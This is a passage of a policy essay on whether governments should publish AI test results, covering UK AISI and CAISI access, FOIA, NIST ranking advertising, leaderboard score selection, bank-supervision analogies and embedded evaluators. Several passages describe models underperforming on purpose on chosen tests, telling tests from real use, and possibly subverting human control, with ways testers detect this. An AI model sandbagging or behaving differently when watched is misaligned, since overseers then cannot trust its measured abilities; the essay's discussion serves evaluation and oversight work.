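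Real buyers have a harder task than those players, because they often don't know whether a developer has a result to reveal. When Narayan declined in January to say which models UK AISI had received, a missing report could have meant that the developer refused the test, that the government withheld the result, or that no test took place. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he told Parliament in July that UK AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He didn't list xAI or Meta, which the January question had also covered. They may have refused, or UK AISI may never have asked them.

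The unravelling argument also depends on readers agreeing about whether a high score is good. A security company might see a high hacking score as a reason to buy a model, while a legislator might see it as a reason to restrict it. The developer therefore can't be sure that publishing a high score will help, or that withholding it will make the developer look weak. Unravelling is more likely for tests of safeguards, since most readers want a model to resist hijacking.

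### What developers did after testers named them

Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with CAISI after it published reports naming their models in 2024, even though the report on Anthropic's model described testers getting past its safeguards. Both partnerships were continuing in May 2026, when three more companies joined. This is evidence against the claim that developers leave as soon as an agency publishes anything unflattering. But CAISI has not published a report mainly about an American model since 2024, so the newer partners may have joined because they expected their results to stay private.

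UK AISI's experience with OpenAI is more informative, because the institute kept publishing. By September 2026 it had named OpenAI's models in reports on hacking ability, cheating and unauthorised actions against outsiders. OpenAI still gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested from 10 to 13 November. The institute published the results under the model's name on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

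The results were alarming. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, called Zero Energy, as a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
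|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

UK AISI turned off the models' hacking safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results. The institute said its findings supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the company's own threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, so the official finding added little to what the company had disclosed. Developers have less to fear from a government report if they have already disclosed the danger themselves.

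OpenAI's continued participation in UK AISI's testing shows that a leading developer will submit an unreleased model to a tester with a record of publicly naming that developer. But OpenAI is only one company, and outsiders can't see whether it would have given UK AISI deeper access in return for secrecy.

### What a US agency can promise to keep secret

An American agency cannot promise complete secrecy, because anyone can request its records under FOIA. The exemption most relevant to developers, Exemption 4, protects confidential business information, but only information the government obtains from outsiders.

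The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The Court dropped a requirement, often imposed by lower courts, to prove that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

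A developer's unreleased model, safeguard designs and internal test results fit this description well. A score that government testers produce fits less well, because the agency did not obtain it from the developer. A federal appeals court relied on a similar distinction in 2010, when it ruled that the Federal Reserve had not obtained the details of its own emergency loans from the borrowing banks. An agency might still argue that publishing a score would reveal something the developer had supplied in confidence. That argument would be weaker after the model's release for any test that customers could repeat.

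A CRADA, the research agreement that a federal laboratory can sign with a company, helps close this gap. The law lets the laboratory's director protect results of the joint research from disclosure, including under FOIA, for up to five years after they are created. This applies only to results that would have counted as confidential if the company had supplied them. The director doesn't have to grant the protection, so the company would want the agreement to guarantee it. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so the public would probably lose interest in most scores before the five years ended.

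CAISI has not published its agreements with developers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those agreements is legally a CRADA. FOIA's exemptions don't authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress, so a developer can't count on keeping a finding from legislators.

NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* for ARIA, another test of AI systems, shows a way to withhold names while still releasing results. In the ARIA pilot, volunteers tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice or television spoilers. The table compares the agreement's terms with those of NIST's 2021 face search form.

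| Term | Face search form | ARIA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What can NIST publish? | It will publish all results | It may publish anonymised results and conversations |
| Does NIST name the developer? | Yes | The developer may identify its own system's responses |
| Can the developer veto publication? | No | No |
| Can the developer withdraw? | Without a record only until NIST receives the software | On 30 days' notice, but NIST can keep using responses it already has |

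The ARIA terms resemble the game that Grossman and Milgrom described. NIST can publish everyone's results, and each developer can then decide whether to claim its own. A developer with strong results has a reason to claim them. If readers know which companies took part, the ones that stay silent will look weak.

CAISI's agreements may be very different from ARIA's form. The form covers an exploratory study of chatbots in three everyday situations, such as planning meals, while CAISI tests unreleased models for abilities that could threaten national security.

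### When Washington kept models from British testers

The most serious interruption to UK AISI's access had no visible connection to the publication of results. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that similar American organisations got access, and that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing.

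On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction, in which the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the day after it appeared (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

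A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a new model can find flaws in government software, officials would want to fix them before more people can use the model. But the official also said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with Narayan's evidence in July that UK AISI was getting early access. Both statements could be true if American testers had always gone first and still left the British time to test before release.

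The White House soon reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan. He describes the original instruction as an order, while Stan describes it as a request. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, since the US government had forced it to suspend two models in June.

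Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Testing then resumed with both companies. UK AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's tests, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

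Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI less than a month after the institute named Mythos 5 in its early August report on unauthorised actions. The report might have given Anthropic its own reason to avoid the institute, but the White House's request is a better explanation. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to give others access. It also let UK AISI test Mythos 5.2 after Washington changed its position, although the institute had not withdrawn its report.

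American officials objected to an ally receiving the models before their own review, whether or not that ally published anything, so a promise of confidentiality from UK AISI would probably not have prevented the interruption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel access and depends on the goodwill of developers. The dispute showed that it also depends on the goodwill of the US government. Since the reversal, developers are allowed to share their models but don't have to, and Washington could withdraw that permission again.

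### Would mandatory testing solve the problem?

Britain could legally require developers to submit their models for testing. Narayan defended the voluntary system in July but did not rule out legislation, eWeek reported. Bills in the US Congress would also make some testing mandatory. Developers that had to take the test could not avoid a bad score by staying away, so an agency could publish results with less fear of losing participants.

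A British law could not settle a disagreement with Washington, though. If Britain required early access to a model and the United States told its developer to refuse, the company would have to defy one government or keep the model out of Britain. It might well keep the model out, leaving both UK AISI and British customers without it.

Developers under a legal duty could also cooperate only minimally. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access, little information and not enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so a developer might offer evaluators its ordinary public service for a few days before launch and say it had complied.

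Such a test could miss abilities that safeguards hide. UK AISI got its Zero Energy results with the models' hacking safeguards turned off. If OpenAI had supplied only the protected version, the models might have refused to attack the network, and the institute would have learned only about the safeguards. The law would also have to specify whether the duty covers only the model or, as eWeek notes, an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

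Legislators could write many of these requirements into law, including a version without safeguards, a minimum number of days for testing, and access to the model's written reasoning, and they could punish companies that refuse. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. If the developer does not provide access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

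Help that testers do not know to ask for is harder to compel. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute non-public tools and met its testers about once a week. A company that expects a public penalty for every weakness may answer the questions it receives and volunteer nothing else. It would still have some reason to cooperate, because it wants to find serious flaws before attackers do.

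Mandatory testing would probably make reluctant developers cooperate more, though willing developers might cooperate less than they would voluntarily. Minimal cooperation is a smaller problem than refusal, because an agency that receives a restricted model three days before launch can still run some tests and tell the public how little access it had.

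## Do government rankings become advertising?

Vendors have less reason to avoid a public test if they can advertise a good result, as face recognition companies routinely do. In the headline of a March announcement, ROC (2025) claimed to rank "#1" in accuracy in NIST's tests. Further down, the announcement ranked ROC second among Western vendors by average error in both the 1:1 and 1:N tests. Its first-place rankings were for particular kinds of photograph.

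### How vendors find a first place

| Announcement | Claim | What else the results showed |
|---|---|---|
| ROC, March 2025 | First in accuracy | Second among Western vendors by average error |
| ROC, after NIST's August 2025 updates | First among Western vendors at verifying border photographs | Third in the world |
| Idemia, June 2026 (fingerprints) | First in search speed | Tenth of 22 for putting the right person at the top of the list |

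ROC turned third place into first by counting only "Western" vendors, which excluded the two ahead of it. NIST has no such category; its face recognition categories describe photographs. It's also unclear which vendors count as Western. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* includes NEC, a Japanese company. In its summary, the article also puts ROC behind NEC on search speed and profile photographs, while ROC said it had the fastest searches of any vendor.

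One of ROC's March claims, that it came first in 1:N matching of booking photographs, is hard to check because the company didn't give the size of the gallery. In results NIST had updated two days earlier, NEC had the lowest error rate for searches of 12 million booking photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. ROC may have meant a smaller gallery or an earlier edition of the table.

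Idemia's fingerprint claim was about software that searches for the person who left a print at a crime scene. Biometric Update's *Idemia emphasizes speed advantage in latest NIST ELFT fingerprint evaluation* reported that the software's average search took about two minutes, compared with six for the next-fastest algorithm. By 27 July, the NIST (2026) report card ranked Idemia second for search speed, so the advertised first place lasted less than two months. The card also ranks the software 19th for the time it takes to prepare each crime-scene print for searching, at 11 seconds compared with 0.39 seconds for the fastest.

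Idemia also promoted its hit rate of 96.1%, meaning its algorithm ranked the right person first in 274 of 285 searches. The best algorithm did so in 283. NIST cautions on the card that a single figure such as a hit rate can't fully represent accuracy. NIST also says there that it can't verify that the software it tested is what Idemia sells.

Companies can get publicity from rankings below first place. Keyless celebrated coming 11th in one category of the March 2025 face test. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* covered an algorithm that climbed from 289th to 178th. In 2024, Innovatrics described itself as third among the top ten vendors that sell complete identification systems, a group that excluded companies selling only the matching software.

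The layout of NIST's table affects these claims too. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) pointed out that the 1:1 table is sorted by default by error rate on visa and border photographs, one of seven datasets it then listed. Most people seemed to take that order as the overall ranking. One vendor appeared fifth even though it had the second-lowest average error across all seven datasets.

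Klare is ROC's chief scientist, and ROC had advertised its average error two weeks earlier. An average is biased toward the datasets with the most errors. In the October 2026 figures, kiosk photographs would account for 56% of the average for a product with the median error rate in all six categories. An airport with kiosks might want that weighting, but a police force wouldn't.

Some announcements draw conclusions that NIST's tests can't support. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security said its "top tier" fairness result meant customers could be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. NIST's tests measure error rates, but legal compliance also depends on how a customer uses the software. In the same announcement, the company described itself as "recognized by" NIST as a top-ranking participant, which a casual reader could take for an endorsement.

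Advertising can bring official results to buyers who would never open NIST's table. Trade coverage suggests that buyers use these results. Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* calls such tests a key reference point for organisations buying large identification systems, though vendors have the clearest interest in making that claim.

### What NIST lets companies say

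NIST's rules on advertising vary by program. Its face recognition form is permissive, while the rules for NIST GenAI, a series of public challenges for generative AI, are much stricter.

| Question | Face recognition form (2021) | NIST GenAI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company publicise its own result? | Yes, "for its own purposes" | Yes, if it doesn't imply government endorsement |
| Can it advertise its rank? | Yes: the form has no restriction | No |
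| Can it name rivals in an advertisement that compares results? | Yes: the form has no restriction | Only with written permission from NIST and the rival |

NIST's face recognition form requires companies to add a link to the test's website and a sentence saying that the results are not an endorsement. NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025), which covers fingerprint software, has nearly the same terms.

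In the GenAI challenges, NIST can publish named rankings, but participants can't use them in commercial promotion. Participants can discuss their own results and circulate NIST's charts unaltered. A company could therefore publish a chart that shows it in first place, as long as it didn't use the chart as an advertisement. That distinction may be hard to apply when a company also uses its blog for marketing.

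The GenAI rules borrow from an older general policy. A federal regulation that NIST reproduced in its staff guidance bars advertising that implies NIST's approval. It also bars citing NIST results to get people to buy a product. Read literally, the second ban would cover most of the announcements above. The face recognition form doesn't mention the regulation, but its specific permission suggests that NIST doesn't apply the ban to these tests.

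The regulation was written for laboratory instruments. NIST worried that a company would advertise the test of one instrument as if it applied to every instrument of that type. This is less of a problem for software, because copies of a program are identical, as long as the company sells the version NIST tested.

None of these documents sets a penalty for misleading advertising. The text of ROC's two 2025 announcements and of Idemia's August 2026 announcement lacks the required no-endorsement sentence, although Innovatrics includes it on its page. NIST may have complained to ROC in private, but it evidently didn't drop the company from the test over the omission, since it published results for a new ROC algorithm in March 2026.

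### When the score measures hacking ability

A disclaimer of government endorsement would do little to limit capability advertising. A developer can use a top hacking score as a selling point even if nobody thinks the government approves of its model. The score could attract security firms that want to find flaws in their own systems, investors who see it as a sign of general ability, and rivals who want to catch up. It could also help an attacker choose a model.

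Developers already publicise such abilities without a government ranking. Z.ai did so when it explained why it was holding back GLM-5.3's weights, and OpenAI did so when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking. Both companies gave useful warnings, but they also told customers that their models were powerful. An outsider can't tell from the wording how much each company wanted the publicity. But keeping government scores secret wouldn't end capability advertising, since developers can advertise their own scores.

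Officials can advertise too. After the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick boasted about American AI. He was promoting a national industry rather than one product, but a buyer could interpret the boast in much the same way as a product advertisement.

These examples are evidence of promotion, but they don't show that a ranking led any developer to build dangerous abilities faster. Showing that would require evidence that a developer moved staff, changed its training or released a model earlier because of a rival's score.

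Face recognition offers a rough check on whether companies focus on improving their rank. Klare compared the ten best recent algorithms in NIST's 1:1 table with the ten best that were more than three years old. If companies mainly wanted to climb the table, they should have improved most on visa and border photographs, which determine its default order. Errors on those photographs fell by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of more than 3 for faces turned away from the camera and 1.3 for kiosk photographs. Errors on booking photographs hardly fell.

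That pattern is weak evidence against the idea that rank was the main motive, because angled faces may have been the easiest remaining problem to fix. Publicity alone evidently doesn't keep progress fast. Klare also found that vendors' error rates had fallen more slowly since 2023 than in the five years before, even though companies were still advertising their rankings.

### How choosing among variants inflates a score

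As with face recognition software, luck can raise a model's score if its developer tests several variants in private and publishes only the best result. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants, and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one variant has a 16% chance of scoring more than 10 points above its true level, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will.

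If errors are normally distributed, the best of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, above the true level. Each additional variant increases this advantage, but by less than the one before.

| Variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | About 20 points |

In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true scores also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the measured scores would be √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The highest scorer of ten would then score about 22 points above the average variant, on average, and half of that lead would be luck. Retesting the winner on new questions would, on average, remove that half.

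This has happened on Chatbot Arena, an influential non-government leaderboard. Its users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that the Arena let a few developers test many variants privately and withhold scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten variants could raise the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale, which isn't comparable with the one in the example above.

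Private testing also gave developers data to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, but the researchers argue that developers were fitting their models to the Arena rather than improving them in general.

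Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that had entered its own models and thought the Arena was showing them to users too rarely. They disclosed this and said their complaints probably helped prompt the Arena to publish a policy in December 2024 promising consistent treatment, but they reported that differences persisted afterwards. The Arena's operators denied that this was unfair, saying any developer was welcome to submit more models. But equal access wouldn't solve the selection problem. If every developer could test up to 27 variants and publish only the best, every score would be too high, and the developers that tested the most variants would still gain the most.

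Singh and colleagues recommended five changes:

- Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.
- Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each developer.
- Remove old models at equal rates, whether they are closed, open-weight or fully open-source.
- Choose which models to show users by how uncertain their scores are, rather than favouring large developers.
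- List every model that leaves the leaderboard. The Arena had officially retired 47 models but silently dropped 205.

NIST's face recognition rules already meet much of the top two requirements, since NIST publishes every completed test and accepts only one algorithm from each developer every four months. AITE will need similar rules before its leaderboard fills up, because a developer can make a new variant of a language model in far less time.

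### When a low score is better

A developer may want a low score on a danger test, especially if a high one could delay a model's release. Choosing which result to submit can lower a score as easily as raise it. Suppose officials apply extra scrutiny to models that score 60 or more, and a model's true score is 65. With a random error of 10 points, a single test would put it below 60 about 31% of the time. If the developer could take ten independent tests and submit the lowest score, that score would be below 60 more than 97% of the time. Counting every result would prevent this as well as inflated scores.

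A developer could also supply a weaker version of the model, leave out tools the model needs, or train it to refuse the test questions. A model may also score low without any decision by the developer. In experiments, researchers have made language models underperform on chosen tests while doing well on others, and have found that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. These results show that a test can miss an ability, but they don't show that this happens often.

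Testers can check for a deliberately low score by training the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps, or by comparing the score with its scores for related skills. For example, a model that writes excellent software but fails simple hacking exercises deserves a closer look. These checks need more access than an ordinary customer gets, so a public leaderboard that tests models only through their developers' services is poorly equipped to detect a deliberately low score.

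### Bands, safeguards and limits on advertising

Publishing bands instead of ranks would stop vendors from advertising differences that are mostly chance. In the crime-scene fingerprint test, for example, the best algorithm missed 2 of 285 prints and Idemia's missed 11. The hit rates that Biometric Update gives for Innovatrics and ROC correspond to 4 and 5 misses, if NIST used the same prints. If the counts are treated as independent, ROC is about one standard error behind the leader and Idemia is about 2.5 behind. An agency could reasonably put the first three in one band and Idemia in the next.

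Bands fit the market Klare describes, in which dozens of vendors offer excellent accuracy and buyers can give more weight to cost, customer support and hardware. But two nearly identical products can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and vendors will advertise being in the top band, as Idemia advertised its fairness result. If models were banded by hacking ability, customers and attackers could still see which ones are strongest, although those models would no longer compete for first place.

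Ranking models by their safeguards would change what developers compete for. A company that wanted to advertise its rank would have to make its model harder to hijack or misuse, which protects other people as well as its customers. This is the most promising change for closed models, as long as the tester also measures how often each model refuses harmless requests. It would work less well for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Officials and defenders would still need to know what the models can do, because a model with a good safeguard score could still be jailbroken in a new way.

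Limits on advertising are easy to write but also easy to get around. The GenAI rules bind only companies that take part, and CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models whose developers have signed no agreement. Journalists, investors and politicians can repeat a published rank whatever the developer agreed to. A complete ban would also keep useful results from buyers.

A better rule for ordinary accuracy tests would require any vendor that advertises a rank to give the category, the date, the number of entrants and its places in the other categories. Idemia could still have promoted its search speed in June 2026, but it would have had to disclose its tenth place for accuracy in the same announcement. NIST could enforce the rule by refusing the next submission from a company that repeatedly broke it. The penalty would be serious for a vendor whose publicity depends on new results, but weak for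 a frontier developer that would rather not be tested.

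## What lies between a public ranking and a secret report?

An agency can warn people about a model without publishing a rank that its developer could advertise or a method that attackers could copy. It can delay the report, publish only part of it, publish only a verdict, or send the report to legislators.

| Design | Who is named | What the public gets | When | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
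| Delayed publication | The developer and the model | Most or all of the results | After release or repair, or on a fixed date | Nobody, if the date is binding; otherwise the agency or the developer |
| Public summary with a restricted annex | Usually the developer | The conclusion and a general description | Often at release | Whoever decides what goes in the annex |
| Pass or fail | Often only those that pass | A verdict against a threshold | When testing ends | The developer, if it can withdraw before failing |
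| Report to legislators | The developer, to the committee | Nothing, or an unclassified version | On a schedule set by law | Officials who control classification |

Governments have already published test results for frontier models after a delay, as US AISI and UK AISI did with their 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they had no public deadline, so customers who adopted the model at release couldn't tell whether a report was coming. Software researchers avoid this problem by setting a publication date when they report a flaw to the vendor.

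A public summary with a confidential annex can give people a conclusion that depends on dangerous evidence, but they can't check whether the evidence supports it. An independent reader who sees that evidence can help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the company had cut from the public version. METR also saw a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

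NIST already runs a pass-or-fail scheme for encryption products. Accredited laboratories test the products, and NIST and its Canadian partner list those that meet the standard. The list doesn't show how narrowly a product passed or which products failed. This suits a buyer who needs only an acceptable product, but it gives companies little reason to exceed the minimum.

A threshold works less well for dangerous capabilities, because announcing that a model has crossed one also advertises the model. If officials keep both the threshold and the verdict secret, as the June executive order allows, outsiders can't check the decision. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

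The article proposes a remedy that would not require publishing scores. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards and models, and government agencies would make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict work for outside clients, so they wouldn't depend on developers for money. NIST would also publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

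The Pentagon's weapons testing office shows how reports to legislators can work. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee operational tests, and its director sends Congress an annual report on named weapons programmes. The office also publishes an unclassified version and puts sensitive details in restricted editions. But a duty to report doesn't protect the office from other kinds of pressure. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

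### Secret bank ratings and public stress tests

US bank regulators keep individual banks' ratings confidential but publish a count of the banks with poor ratings. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) in six areas: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give it an overall rating, called CAMELS after the initials of the six areas. The bank's directors and senior managers see the ratings, but federal rules forbid the bank to reveal them. FOIA also has an exemption for bank examination reports. Every quarter the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes the number of banks with an overall rating of 4 or 5, but not their names.

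The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests on the largest banks and publishes the results by name. It estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a severe invented recession. Leaving out taxes and dividends, the calculation is roughly:

stressed capital ratio = (starting capital + income before losses − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the hypothetical recession, it earns $4 billion before losses and loses $9 billion. Its capital ratio falls from 12% to 7%, still above the 4.5% minimum. Every bank faces the same main scenario, so readers can compare the results.

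Regulators keep bank ratings secret partly to prevent runs. If a bank's rating of 4 became public, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared. This reason doesn't apply to AI, because a weak model doesn't get weaker when customers stop using it.

#### What publication did to markets

The first stress test, in 2009, covered 19 companies and projected losses of about $600 billion over two years. The Fed told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, and by November they had added more than $77 billion. Publishing the results doesn't fully explain the increase, because the Fed had ordered it. The Treasury had also offered capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately, which made it safer to publish bad results.

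Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that before the 2009 stress test results appeared, investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Share prices then fell more at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. A detailed score therefore gave investors information that a simple pass or fail would not have.

Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner also studied later tests. They measured the size of share price movements regardless of direction, because a 3% rise at one bank and a 3% fall at another would average to zero. When the Fed published results, prices moved more than usual and trading increased. The effects seemed larger for riskier banks.

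Publishing a verdict can also mislead people. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the Irish government was seeking an international rescue, largely because of bank losses. An AI test that was too easy could give similar false reassurance.

#### What it did to banks and regulators

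Regulators have had to publish their formal orders against banks since 1989. John Jordan, Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that a bank's share price fell by about 5% when the market learned of such an order.

Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy examined how the 1989 law changed regulators' behaviour. Once their orders were public, regulators issued more of them and acted sooner, especially in places where more people read newspapers. They also relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble, and their orders contained more boilerplate. Uninsured deposits fell at the banks that received orders. Those banks' capital ratios improved, but banks also failed faster. Publication can therefore make a regulator more active but its documents less informative.

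Banks may also prepare for the test itself. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a stress test began, then reversed the increase. An AI developer could strengthen a model's safeguards for a test and relax them later, so an agency would need to test again after release.

Confidential supervision can change behaviour too. Hirtle, Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans, without lower growth or profits. But examiners can order a bank to change, and CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over AI developers.

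Even examiners with legal powers can fail to get a problem fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors learned of the findings only when the Fed published its review seven weeks later.

### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Anthropic compares its newest outside evaluators to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the arrangement lets evaluators examine information that the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users.

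METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). But Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

These rights are much stronger than METR's early ones. In its first work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's early 2026 assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

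Under older terms that were still in use, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October 2026. The reviewers say that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still affect a report if evaluators avoid findings they expect the company to block.

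In May, METR (2026) publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence supported that conclusion.

#### A public conclusion with most of the evidence removed

METR's first large assessment with the new access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

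METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether they affected its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could see how much was missing, though they couldn't check the conclusions for themselves.

The private access was still useful. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less certain and described a figure above two as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR used one of the private indicators to calculate that research was 1.97 times as fast.

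METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. The public would not have learned of this disagreement from a fully confidential review.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. The four do different work and have described different terms.

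| Evaluator and company | Work | Publication | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | METR publishes its results without a company veto | Information in agreed sensitive categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models subvert human control | Two public reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
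| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of tests for deception and similar behaviour | A public report under Transluce's editorial control | Confidential information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | A search for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards models for good results | Independent publication | Confidential information |
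| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

OpenAI's terms also allow for delay. In September the company said assessors should give developers time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay can protect users if it has a firm limit. Without one, a developer could postpone a report until interest in the model had passed.

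The ban on discussing internal-only models most directly affects the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public report will cover only released ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so the arrangement resembles a public summary with a restricted annex. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes none for its assessments either.

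Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work. For example, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

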